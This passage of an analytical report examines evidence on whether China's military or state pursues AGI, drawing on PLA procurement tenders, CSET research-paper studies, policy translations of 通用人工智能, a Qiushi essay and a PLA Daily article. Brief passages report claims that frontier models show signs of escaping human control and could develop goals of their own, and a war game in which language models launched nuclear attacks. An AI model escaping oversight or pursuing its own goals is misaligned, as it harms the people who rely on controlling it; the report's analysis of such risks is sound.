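McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that their data contains no classified documents, so it almost certainly understates what the PLA buys, and they do not claim that it is representative. Each notice also lists at most three bidders, which makes competition hard to measure. The award study is easier to check than the tender study because it gives the winner and the Chinese title of many contracts. The tender study does not cite individual tenders, though the researchers invite readers to contact them about sources.

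Within those limits, the method is good at identifying suppliers, including many that an analyst who watched only the big defence conglomerates would miss. State-owned defence companies and military-linked institutes still lead the list, but 243 of the 338 organisations with at least two awards were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The contracts were also spread widely across 1,560 organisations, with the top 25 winning 23 percent of them.

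The tenders also show what the PLA worries about. The many requests for help finding submarines make sense for a navy that fears American submarines, and the interest in tracking satellites fits a military that expects to fight in space.

Changes over time are harder to interpret than the study suggests. McFaul and colleagues lack a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so they compare only May to December of each year. AI-related award notices in those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. This is an increase of 20 percent, but they report 16 percent, seemingly because they divided the increase by the 2024 figure instead of the 2023 one. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, so the average value per notice fell by about 6 percent, though a change in the number of unpriced notices could explain that. The PLA either bought more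 AI through public notices or published more of what it bought, but the figures don't show a move towards bigger projects.

Sharper changes are easier to see. The Anhui tender came about two months after DeepSeek released R1. WireScreen's John Costello could also see military buyers adapt to export controls over about a year by lowering their technical requirements and using shell companies.

The same approach might one day detect a powerful language model that the PLA had trained itself. If the PLA gave such a model to ordinary units, contractors would have to connect their software to it, and some tenders would probably mention it by name or as "a certain large model". In the notices that researchers have described so far, the named models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other commercial developers.

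## What scientific papers and patents reveal

Scientists would have to do the research before the PLA could train its own general-purpose model, and scientists normally publish. Papers can therefore show an effort years before anyone writes a tender, and they also name the people doing the work.

An analyst collects papers using search terms that describe the field, then examines the information that accompanies the text. Author affiliations show where the work happens, and the acknowledgements often show who paid for it. Co-authorship shows who works together, such as a civilian professor who repeatedly writes papers with officers from a military university. Citations show which papers other scientists build on, though they take years to accumulate.

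Patents also show which organisation claims an invention. They are less useful for judging whether China's military is pursuing AGI, because each covers a particular technique and an organisation can pursue AGI without mentioning it in a patent. The Rocket Force university's target-detection patent, for example, concerns a single task. Patents can also appear late, since China normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, unless the applicant requests earlier publication.

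### 850 papers on general AI

William Hannas, once the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China, has led most of the published work on Chinese AGI research. In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), Hannas and three colleagues at CSET and Georgetown University checked whether Chinese scientists who said they were working towards AGI had published research to match.

The team divided the problem into a dozen topics, including memory, reasoning, planning, artificial emotion and brain-like chips. They searched Chinese and international collections in both Chinese and English and found about 500 documents, mostly from 2018 to 2022. To find more, they gave each paper two points for a subject expert's approval and one point each for a good journal, national-level funding, many citations and many downloads. They then looked for other work by anyone who had written a paper that scored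 at least three, which added about 130 papers. Further searches by funding code, conference and known scientist brought the final sample to 850.

These papers list more than 2,000 authors and 370 Chinese institutions. Hannas and colleagues concluded that China's research on general AI is genuine and draws on a broad talent base.

The research is real, but whether it counts as AGI research depends on the team's definition. Robot navigation and computer vision could qualify as steps towards AGI, and the same searches would probably find hundreds of papers from British or Japanese universities too, a comparison the team did not make. Only 61 papers discussed AGI itself without tackling one of the dozen topics. CSET's 2022 study, *China's Advanced AI Research*, described work at some 30 organisations and used "general AI" for broadly capable software that might be less capable than a person.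 That is a lower standard than AGI as defined here. The 2023 study also acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements used to select papers.

The finding about talent is sounder, but 86 percent of the 1,760 authors the team recorded individually appear on only one paper, so the broad base includes many people who may have worked on the subject only once. The team also reports that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the sample. But 587 is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, which count a paper written jointly by two of them twice, so their real share is almost certainly smaller.

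### Routes other than large language models

Most outside observers look for Chinese AGI work in large language models, which learn by predicting text. The 2022 study also covered two other routes to AGI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Brain-inspired AI copies the structure or learning rules of brains, for instance by using artificial neurons that send timed pulses. Brain-computer interfaces connect a person's brain directly to a machine, in the hope that the two together will think better than either alone.

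A fourth route, embodied AI, puts the software in a robot, vehicle or simulated world so that it learns by acting. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of Chinese papers on the subject rose almost continuously from the second quarter of 2023 and spiked in the second quarter of 2025. The 15th Five-Year Plan also encourages embodied AI and "swarm intelligence" in its sentence on exploring paths to general AI, according to ChinaTalk's translation in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

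Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 that addressed the models' weaknesses. They also collected public statements, including one from Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), who likened China's progress on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

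These papers came from a search for criticism, so they don't show how common the doubts are. Some of the doubters also build large models. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, thinks that human-level AI must be embodied, but he also thinks that making models bigger "still has a long way to go". The study came out in January 2025, and large models have since become much better at the reasoning it said they lacked.

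Research on another route to AGI is not necessarily aimed at AGI either. The CSET team identified 4,078 Chinese papers on brain-computer interfaces, only a few of which focused specifically on AGI. Hannas and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the research on embodied AI will speed up AGI and how much will simply produce better robots. MERICS, a German research institute on China, lists growth, military power and "possibly" AGI among the benefits Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI.

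Spending is just as hard to measure. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 percent of Chinese government spending on AGI may go to routes other than large models. He based this estimate on the number of funding items he had seen in official documents, so a small grant counted as much as a large one. He added that nobody knows the exact figures.

These routes still matter in the search for a hidden programme. Zhu's approach, which he calls "small data, big tasks", could need far fewer chips than training a frontier language model, so an analyst who watched only model releases and computing clusters might miss a military version. However, today's most capable general systems all developed from large language models, so a programme on another route would probably be easier to hide but further from its goal.

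### BIGAI and Wuhan

BIGAI is the clearest case of the Chinese state openly supporting AGI research. It was founded in 2020, the year Zhu returned from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he had run a research centre for 18 years. In October 2022 it began hosting China's only national key laboratory for general AI. Zhu is quite open about wanting a system that can handle unlimited tasks, set tasks for itself and act on built-in values. Such a system would go well beyond a general-purpose chatbot. BIGAI had 39 papers in the CSET sample, and it works closely with Peking and Tsinghua universities.

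Zhu is also involved in AI work in Wuhan, a city in central China that *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes as a test bed for AGI. The paper relies mostly on local news, institute websites and government notices. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general AI platform" to bring AI into the city's industry and research. In November 2022 a Peking University institute opened in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. It is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of software agents that officials could use to test policies and monitor the movement of people. The developers hope the system will grow towards AGI as it learns from the city.

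The evidence for central backing is weaker than Hannas and colleagues suggest. They say a January 2025 guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, confirmed state support for the simulator. But the passage they quote is a call for realistic simulations with many agents and does not mention Wuhan or its simulator. The simulator's stated purpose is social governance. The only direct link to defence in their account is the Wuhan Supercomputing Center, which serves national defence as well as aerospace and genetics. It stands next to the centre that hosts CASIA's large model, but that does not make them part of the same programme.

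### Looking for a military goal

Ordinary academic interest can explain most of the 850 papers, because scientists everywhere study memory, planning and robot learning. BIGAI and its key laboratory show that the state wants at least to explore AGI. The studies offer very little evidence of a military goal, partly because Hannas and colleagues left out most papers on military applications for covering old technology.

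None of the 12 institutions with the most papers in the 2023 study is a PLA university. The twelfth had 35 papers, so the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had at most 35 and possibly none. The embodied AI study lists two of the Seven Sons of National Defence, Beihang University with 16 papers and the Beijing Institute of Technology with 13. Paper counts cannot show which of this work was for the military.

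The closest personal link to the PLA is Wang Feiyue, one of the ten most prolific authors in the 2023 sample. Wang held senior posts at CASIA and NUDT and studied social computing and intelligent control. The CSET researchers do not say which of his papers came from the NUDT post, or whether the PLA paid for any of them. Someone could check the affiliations and acknowledgements on his papers. Apart from Wang's post, the researchers describe no general AI work at a PLA university.

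Even a military grant would be weak evidence on its own, because defence agencies fund a lot of basic research without a particular weapon in mind. Hannas, Chang and Chou note that Zhu's research at UCLA had support from several American defence grants, including some from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Those grants did not make his laboratory part of an American military AGI programme. Better evidence would be a series of PLA university papers that test one system on many unrelated tasks, acknowledge the same military funder and have co-authors from a group such as BIGAI.

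### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

A secret programme might stop its scientists from publishing, and an outsider might notice, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942. According to the Linda Hall Library, he looked through foreign journals for articles on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, and found nothing new from Britain, the United States or Germany in two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a fission bomb.

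Flyorov could notice the silence because the field was small and had recently produced many papers. Physicists had discovered fission in December 1938, and within months rival teams in Paris and New York were racing to publish. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) could still cite numerous recent papers, most of them foreign, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Flyorov also knew the subject first-hand, having helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits by itself.

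The Americans had also stopped publishing on fission quite suddenly. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to arrange a voluntary ban in 1939 and failed when the French team insisted on publishing. American papers continued until June 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published a step toward making plutonium and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, so the ban took only a few weeks to work. The journal published the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

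But Breit's committee acted without the government, more than a year before President Roosevelt told his advisers to explore building a bomb. A reader who noticed the silence in late 1940 would have been right that physicists were worried but wrong to infer a large state project. Flyorov was also wrong about Germany, which decided not to go ahead with a bomb. German scientists had stopped publishing on anything with possible military uses when the war began, so their silence about fission was much weaker evidence of a bomb project.

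Flerov's letter may not have made much difference either. According to the museum profile *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. The historian David Holloway says in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*) that in October 1941 a Soviet spy had already passed on a British report that said a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it, partly because the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, including some about German work.

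### Would the same method work for AI?

Most of the conditions that helped Flyorov don't hold for AI. Hundreds of Chinese institutions publish on it, and researchers can post papers online without going through an editor like Tate. Companies also withhold research for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training method, and it gave competition as one reason. If DeepSeek stopped publishing tomorrow, a wish to protect its methods would explain the change at least as well as a military contract. Foreign readers who lose access to a database can also mistake that for a halt in publication.

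University scientists are better to track, because they need publications for promotion and have less commercial reason to hide their work. An analyst could record what the following groups publish now and check again every six months.

| Group | Scientists to follow | Papers in the CSET samples | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIGAI | Zhu Songchun, Yang Yaodong | 39 | State-backed work on AGI |
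| CASIA | Xu Bo, Zeng Yi, Zhang Tielin | 152 | Brain-inspired AI |
| CASIA and NUDT | Wang Feiyue | At least 7 | Post at a PLA university |
| Beihang University | Its embodied AI authors | 16 | Seven Sons university |
| Zhejiang University | Wu Fei | 61 | Comparison group |

*The Beihang figure covers embodied AI papers from January 2022 to September 2025. The others cover general AI papers from 2018 to 2022.*

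The analyst should count every paper by the named scientists instead of asking an expert to pick the relevant ones, because a change of expert could be mistaken for a change in China's research. Hannas and colleagues could not match 30 percent of first authors in English-language publications to their Chinese names, so each scientist's record should include the name in Chinese and English, along with an employer.

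Groups are better to track than individuals because they publish more often, so a long gap is less likely to be chance. BIGAI's 39 papers appeared in a little over two years, or about 17 a year. If papers appeared at random at that rate, a given six-month period would have none less than one time in a thousand. On the same assumption, a scientist with seven papers in five years would publish nothing in about a quarter of years.

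A partial fall in publications is harder to interpret. A group like BIGAI that averages 17 papers a year would publish eight or fewer by luck alone in just over 1 percent of years, so an analyst watching twenty such groups would see a false alarm about once every four years. False alarms would be more frequent in practice because papers bunch around conference deadlines. The analyst should therefore decide in advance how large a fall to treat as significant.

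A fall in publications would be most suspicious if several members of a group stopped publishing on general AI within a few months of each other but kept their university posts, while the comparison group published as before. The analyst would then have to rule out a new company, a lost grant or a change in research fashion as the cause. A careful programme could also get around the test by letting its scientists keep publishing harmless work, as Breit's committee did in 1940.

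The test would work poorly at NUDT because secrecy rules already limit what researchers publish, so outsiders have little to compare a gap in publishing with. Outsiders would learn more from a new run of open papers on general AI than from a gap.

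## Policy documents and the Chinese word for AGI

Scientific papers describe the systems their authors are working on, but government plans often give only a label, 通用人工智能. Part of the disagreement among analysts about whether the Chinese state wants AGI is over how to translate that label.

### Two readings

通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI because 通用 means only "suitable for general use". Officials also use 通用 in 通用大模型, which refers to large models that are not limited to one industry. The words "artificial general intelligence" don't mention human ability either, but English speakers, unlike Chinese writers, have mostly settled on one meaning.

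Some writers define the term. In January 2026 the Party newspaper People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), an interview with Zeng Yi of CASIA. In the excerpts translated in China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, Zeng describes AGI as a tool that generalises well and "approaches or reaches the level of human intelligence", and superintelligence as something that would surpass people in every respect and develop its own consciousness. Zeng's definition of AGI is the usual English one, or very close to it.

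More often, the only clue to what 通用人工智能 means is a contrast with another term. If a text contrasts it with 专用人工智能 (AI for a specific task), reading it as "general-purpose AI" is usually enough to make sense of it. If the text treats it as another name for 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), the writer more likely means AGI. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft paper on AI governance by Tsinghua University and Alibaba, does both. It says that AI may be moving from specialised to general uses, and that this marks a leap from weak AI to "strong AI (通用人工智能)".

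The English acronym is less ambiguous than the Chinese term. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used it in 2024 when he said the company's goal was AGI.

The work a policy funds can also settle what 通用人工智能 means. Slides on the "通用人工智能 industry" from CCID (2025), a state research institute, give market figures for large language models. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025), an article that warns against comparing AI with nuclear technology, treats language models as the leading example of 通用人工智能. In both cases the technology already exists, so "general-purpose AI" is the better translation. Funding for BIGAI is different because Zhu Songchun wants far more than a chatbot. The institute's brochure, titled "Towards 通用人工智能", presents Tongtong, a virtual little girl released in 2024, as the world's first "general intelligent agent".

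Many policies fund both kinds of work. In May 2023 the Beijing city government published measures to promote 通用人工智能. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. In *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan (2026) finds that they hardly differ from ordinary AI policy. Each is right about part of the document. The measures offer shared compute, training data and support for uses in medicine and finance, which any AI industry would want. They also call for "new paths" to 通用人工智能 through robots and brain-inspired systems, which makes more sense if the city had AGI in mind.

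### National texts from 2017 to 2026

In July 2017, the State Council issued *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The term appears once, in the phrase 通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "mathematical models and theory of general AI". The plan lists this as a research topic and sets no date or target for it. Johnson also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but researchers use "generalisation" for any system that can handle data it has not seen before, including a program that only reads X-rays.

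In October 2018, Xi Jinping held a study session on AI with the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. He urged scientists to venture into the 无人区, or "no man's land", at the frontier of the field. Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI, but argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". That is possible, but leaders make similar appeals about many sciences.

The Politburo first gave the term prominence in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the official readout of a meeting on the economy, it told officials to 重视通用人工智能发展, or "attach importance to the development of general AI", and to guard against the risks. Chan at one point calls this meeting a study session on AI, which would have carried more weight. In a 2026 article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state research academy for information technology, counts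 only two study sessions on AI under Xi, in October 2018 and April 2025.

People's Daily then explained the term in an article that used the Politburo's phrase as its title. Chan cites the article as evidence for the general-purpose reading because it contrasts 通用人工智能 with AI for specific tasks. But the passage he quotes also describes it as "strong AI" that can generalise "in a human-like way" from one case to others. The example that follows is a more modest system that takes in text, images and speech, recalls related experience and applies it to a new task. A reader in 2023 could have taken that as a description of AGI or of the next generation of chatbots. The article therefore doesn't settle which reading is right, and the Politburo may have meant something different from the newspaper's explanation.

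At the study session of April 2025, Xi spoke about AI at length without mentioning AGI, so Johnson infers a lot when he calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. Xi told the Politburo that China should 占领先机、赢得优势. Johnson translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but the Chinese phrase has no word for "decisive". 先机 is an early opening, the sort of advantage a company gets by entering a market first. Xi did ask for advances in basic theory and for Chinese hardware and software that foreigners could not cut off, but the headline of the official readout included 突出应用导向, "emphasise applications".

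The AI+ plan, which does not mention AGI, followed in August 2025. In the Chinese text, the numerical targets are for more than 70 percent of potential users to adopt new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". China could meet the 2027 and 2030 targets with the models it already had. The plan also covers research, and its first action is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, including large models for science. But Johnson's claim that the plan "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" depends on counting agents and large models as AGI.

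The five-year plan of March 2026 has the strongest wording of the five main texts. It calls for exploring paths to general AI (探索通用人工智能发展路径). Xinhua, the state news agency, translates 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The term probably does not refer to general-purpose chatbots, because millions of Chinese people were already using them by then, and it would have been odd to tell officials to look for a path to them. The same sentence of the plan promotes embodied AI, which was also one of the "new paths" in Beijing's 2023 measures.

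The weaker reading is still defensible. 发展路径 can also mean the course an existing industry should take, and CCID used it that way in its slides on large models. Xinhua's translators may simply have chosen the standard English equivalent. On balance, the plan probably does refer to AGI, at least as a possibility to investigate.

It is unclear how much the line commits the government to do. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the first writer noted that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A later commenter replied that five-year plans usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted, so the line would commit state resources and more concrete policies should follow within months. DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of expert comments, does call this plan "a central orienting document for Chinese policy through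 2030". But local leaders can only be judged on measurable results, and the word "explore" doesn't specify any.

Chongqing already has an institute for general AI, and in July 2026 its government published *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, an AI plan that runs to 2030. Its main targets are a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion) and the same 90 percent adoption rate as in the AI+ plan. One city can't show what every province will do, but these targets are what one would expect if officials cared mainly about adoption and growth.

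### The intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the international governance of AI. It comes closer than any of the plans to the ideas behind the American race, though it never uses 通用人工智能. Its author, who signs as 青原 (Qing Yuan), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan writes that during an 智能爆发, or "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

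An intelligence explosion usually means that AI improves itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". That reading is possible because 爆发 is a common word for rapid growth, which Tsinghua and Alibaba use for the boom in generative AI. But the stricter meaning fits this essay better. Qing Yuan has already written that advanced agents show signs of continuous "self-evolution", and a boom in AI products would not explain why machines might acquire goals of their own.

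It is harder to tell whose view the passage represents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who follows Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, jacquesthibs notes, and the passage does not call for slowing AI down.

The essay's place in the journal supports the more cautious view. Xi's speeches have the highest standing in *Qiushi*. One issue in 2026, for instance, opened with his remarks on future industries, according to Manoj's *Deep Dive into Qiushi's Latest Edition*. Qing Yuan's essay appeared under the heading "Focus on AI", and the byline gives no office or institution. The essay quotes Xi on the need to keep AI safe and controllable, but it does not attribute the sentence about human survival to him.

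Party journals had also published a very different view that year. In June the magazine 红旗文稿 carried an article by Yang Jianlei (2026), which *Qiushi* reposted on its website. Yang argued that AI is a "production tool", not a mind separate from people, and that myths about it could lead to strategic misjudgement. In September China dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). That month, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

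On the other hand, the editors repeated the whole paragraph containing the warning in a shorter article on the journal's website on 27 November, so it was not a slip they regretted. Qing Yuan may also have been writing for foreign governments as well as Party members. The essay came out three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, where Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and much of it argues for international cooperation and criticises export controls.

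The essay is good evidence that people trusted to write for the Party's main journal take an intelligence explosion seriously, but it doesn't show that they want one. Leaders who believed the warning might hold back from pursuing AGI, or they might decide that China had to build it first.

### Is AGI a goal of the Chinese state?

Johnson makes the fullest case that China is pursuing AGI, which he calls a "top-priority project" in the Party's technology planning. He argues that Beijing supports both frontier research and adoption, because adoption brings growth and legitimacy, and research could give China an AGI that it controls. He traces the aim from the 2017 plan through local programmes. Anhui Province had a three-year plan for general AI, and a related national competition in December 2023 drew more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai invited projects in five branches of general AI,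 including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

The main problem with this case is the translation of 通用 ("general"), which Johnson nearly always treats as a reference to AGI. In June 2025, for example, China's industry ministry told officials to coordinate 通用大模型 (general large models) and 行业专用大模型 (large models for particular industries). Johnson concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". A ministry that wanted factories to use chatbots and image-recognition software would have written the same instruction. Johnson also says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, although he himself quotes it from the 2017 plan.

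His argument suggests the reply that AI companies are trying to reach AGI by improving general models, so a state that pays for better general models is helping them get there, whatever it calls the policy. This is a fair point about the effects of Chinese policy, but it doesn't establish the policy's aim. It also makes Johnson's thesis hard to test, because if supporting research and supporting adoption both count as pursuing AGI, almost no AI policy could count against the thesis.

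Chan thinks that policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which helps the countries that use it well. He gives two other reasons for their lack of interest in a race. Many people in China doubt that current methods will soon lead to AGI, and they don't assume that the first country to build it would stay ahead permanently. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said that Chinese teams can copy a technical path quickly once someone has shown it works.

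The five-year plan is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Chan's view, because it came out a month after his article and seems to refer to AGI. He held the same view when he testified to Congress after the plan's release, and the plan's half-sentence about exploring paths is compatible with that view. He is less convincing on whether Beijing might be hiding its aims. He argues that official documents have openly used 通用人工智能, which would be strange if the government wanted to keep its AGI aims secret. But earlier in the same article he says that the term in those documents seems to mean general-purpose AI. If so, its appearance there can't show that Beijing is open about AGI. His other evidence about secrecy, which concerns the government's actions on chips, data centres and open-weight models, does not depend on the translation.

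Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reach a similar conclusion in The Wire China, but rely more on the views of influential people in China. They report that most of the government's influential advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They also point to the Party's 2024 resolution on economic reform, which was followed by a law to protect private companies. These changes fit a government that wants businesses to innovate and adopt AI better than they fit one preparing a centralised project.

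That evidence dates quickly. Advisers who doubted in September 2025 that AGI was near may think differently after the advances of 2026, and the five-year plan, published six months after the article, includes an instruction to officials to explore AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke allowed for such changes, writing that top leaders had "yet to make it a national priority or target" and that it was unclear whether those leaders wanted AGI at all. The plan sets no target for AGI, so that part of their claim still holds, though the support for it is weaker than when they wrote it.

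Jacob Stokes takes a position between the two camps in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He considers four ways to interpret China's behaviour and concludes that its approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but does not guide Chinese AI development as it guides Silicon Valley's, and might never do so.

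Concluding that every interpretation is partly right is safe but not very informative, because almost any new document would fit that conclusion. The claim that AGI is becoming more prominent in policy is more useful because readers can test it against the record. The term appeared as a research topic in 2017, in a Politburo readout in 2023 and in a five-year plan in 2026. The rise has not been steady, since the term was missing from Xi's study session and the AI+ plan between 2023 and 2026. Stokes's description still fits the national texts better than Johnson's, and since March 2026 it has fit them slightly better than Chan's. If the detailed policies that follow the five-year plan set dates or budgets for human-level AI, the case for Johnson's view will become much stronger.

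### From civilian plans to the military

All four positions concern the Chinese state as a whole and rest mainly on civilian sources. Johnson mentions "political-military integration" only in passing. The AI+ plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, but not defence. The State Council would probably have written the same plan whether or not the Central Military Commission had ordered an AGI programme, so the absence of AGI from the plan is very weak evidence that no such programme exists.

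The five-year plan's line is no better as evidence that the PLA is pursuing AGI. A government could tell universities and companies to explore AGI without giving the PLA any part in it. The Politburo's texts are slightly more informative than the State Council's, because Xi leads the Politburo and chairs the commission. If he came to see AGI as decisive for national power, both bodies would probably hear about it, though he could also tell the generals in private.

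## What Chinese officers write about AGI

Chinese officers publish a great deal about AI, and at least one of their articles is about AGI. That article's value as evidence depends on where it appeared, who wrote it, whether it sets out doctrine or opinion, whether others repeated it, and whether funding or orders followed.

### How to weigh a military text

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, and the commission's Political Work Department runs it, according to USC Libraries' *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily)*. The political scientist Jaehwan Lim writes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that nothing appears in the paper without institutional authorisation. An article in PLA Daily therefore shows what the PLA is willing to let its soldiers read, but the editors may have printed it for a modest reason. *The "Cans"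 and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) was written for a series in the navy's newspaper that taught sailors about intelligent warfare after Xi had called for more unmanned forces.

Some books are more authoritative than any newspaper essay. *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015) recommends guidelines from CNA, an American research organisation. Under these guidelines, the most authoritative PLA books usually have chief editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and several PLA departments have coordinated the text. China Brief's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* points out that one officer's writing, by contrast, may reflect neither the PLA's position nor what its equipment can do.

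The best-known PLA book on strategy is *The Science of Military Strategy*. The National Defense University's version is a core textbook for senior officers, according to China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* says one of the first tests of an analyst's credibility is whether they prefer this textbook to *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two colonels. But Air University, which educates US Air Force officers, cautions that the textbook "is not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking".

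An author's job matters because it limits what the author can know. Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reports that Sun Zheng, of the commission's strategic planning office, lectured the Politburo on military modernisation in July 2026. An article by Sun about AGI would be better evidence of the PLA's plans than one by a professor, who may know the research well without having seen any plans.

Intelligentization is one idea that the PLA both repeated and acted on. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that the 2020 edition of the strategy textbook made it the dominant model of future war. Military units asked for AI tools in thousands of tenders. In 2025 the PLA turned an existing college into a university for its Information Support Force and paraded unmanned units, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues,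 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND.

### An article about AGI in PLA Daily

On 21 January 2025, PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on page 7, in a long-running column on intelligentized warfare. Both belong to the College of Joint Operations at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. The article is a signed essay, so it counts as opinion, though by a well-placed author. An annotated English translation appeared in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum.

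Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science itself, not merely improve existing weapons, and they write that future operations must treat it as a priority. They ask whether AGI could become an "ultimate deterrent", a weapon so powerful that nobody can use it. They write that AGI will deter an enemy much less if commanders keep the authority to fire, but that machines will decide who lives and dies if commanders hand that authority to AGI. They add that nobody has practical experience with AGI, so each side could easily overestimate what the other has.

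They also think AGI favours the attacker. The best defence would then be to strike first, which would make war more likely. They end by telling readers to prioritise cooperating with AGI and guarding against an adversary's AGI "surprise strike". The Chinese word, 突袭, means a sudden attack, not an unexpected technical advance.

Rong and Hu insist that AI must stay under human control, and cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he knows of no case in which a lesser intelligence controlled a greater one. They also wrongly credit Cornell University with an experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks in a war game. Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech and other institutions ran the experiment and posted their paper on a site that Cornell hosts. Press reports made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu probably learned of the work from the press. Nothing in their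 article suggests that they had seen secret PLA research on AGI.

The article spells out 通用人工智能 once and then uses the English acronym. The translator infers from this that Rong and Hu mean AGI in the transformative sense, not the general-purpose AI of Chinese industrial policy. The editor's note supports that reading, because it describes AGI as intelligence on par with that of humans. The acronym settles how to translate the term, but Rong and Hu seem to apply it to everything from today's chatbots to superintelligence. They call large language models "a representative form of AGI" and write that AGI already makes fewer mistakes than people in operations. They also say AGI is incapable of grasping the practical side of war, which is inconsistent with the editor's description of it as equal to human intelligence.

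The article shows that senior PLA teachers were thinking about AGI as a strategic danger by January 2025, and that editors at the commission's newspaper wanted soldiers to read about it. It does not describe a programme, a budget, a responsible unit or a deadline. Rong and Hu advise readers to study AGI to avoid falling behind, which would be sensible whether or not the PLA had a secret programme. The translator writes that when Hu discusses AGI in PLA Daily, "it is not futurism", but much of the article consists of open questions about the future, which are not plans even when someone of Hu's rank asks them.

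Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes a project with a narrower aim at the officers' own college, a program that leads virtual forces in war games. The program imitates a human commander's experience and personality. The college keeps it in a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

### The missing follow-up

The translator found no follow-up to the article. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models and linking sensors to command systems. Xinhua and Guangming Daily reposted the article, but Wang and colleagues found that such outlets republished many PLA Daily essays on AI, so the reposts are not a special endorsement.

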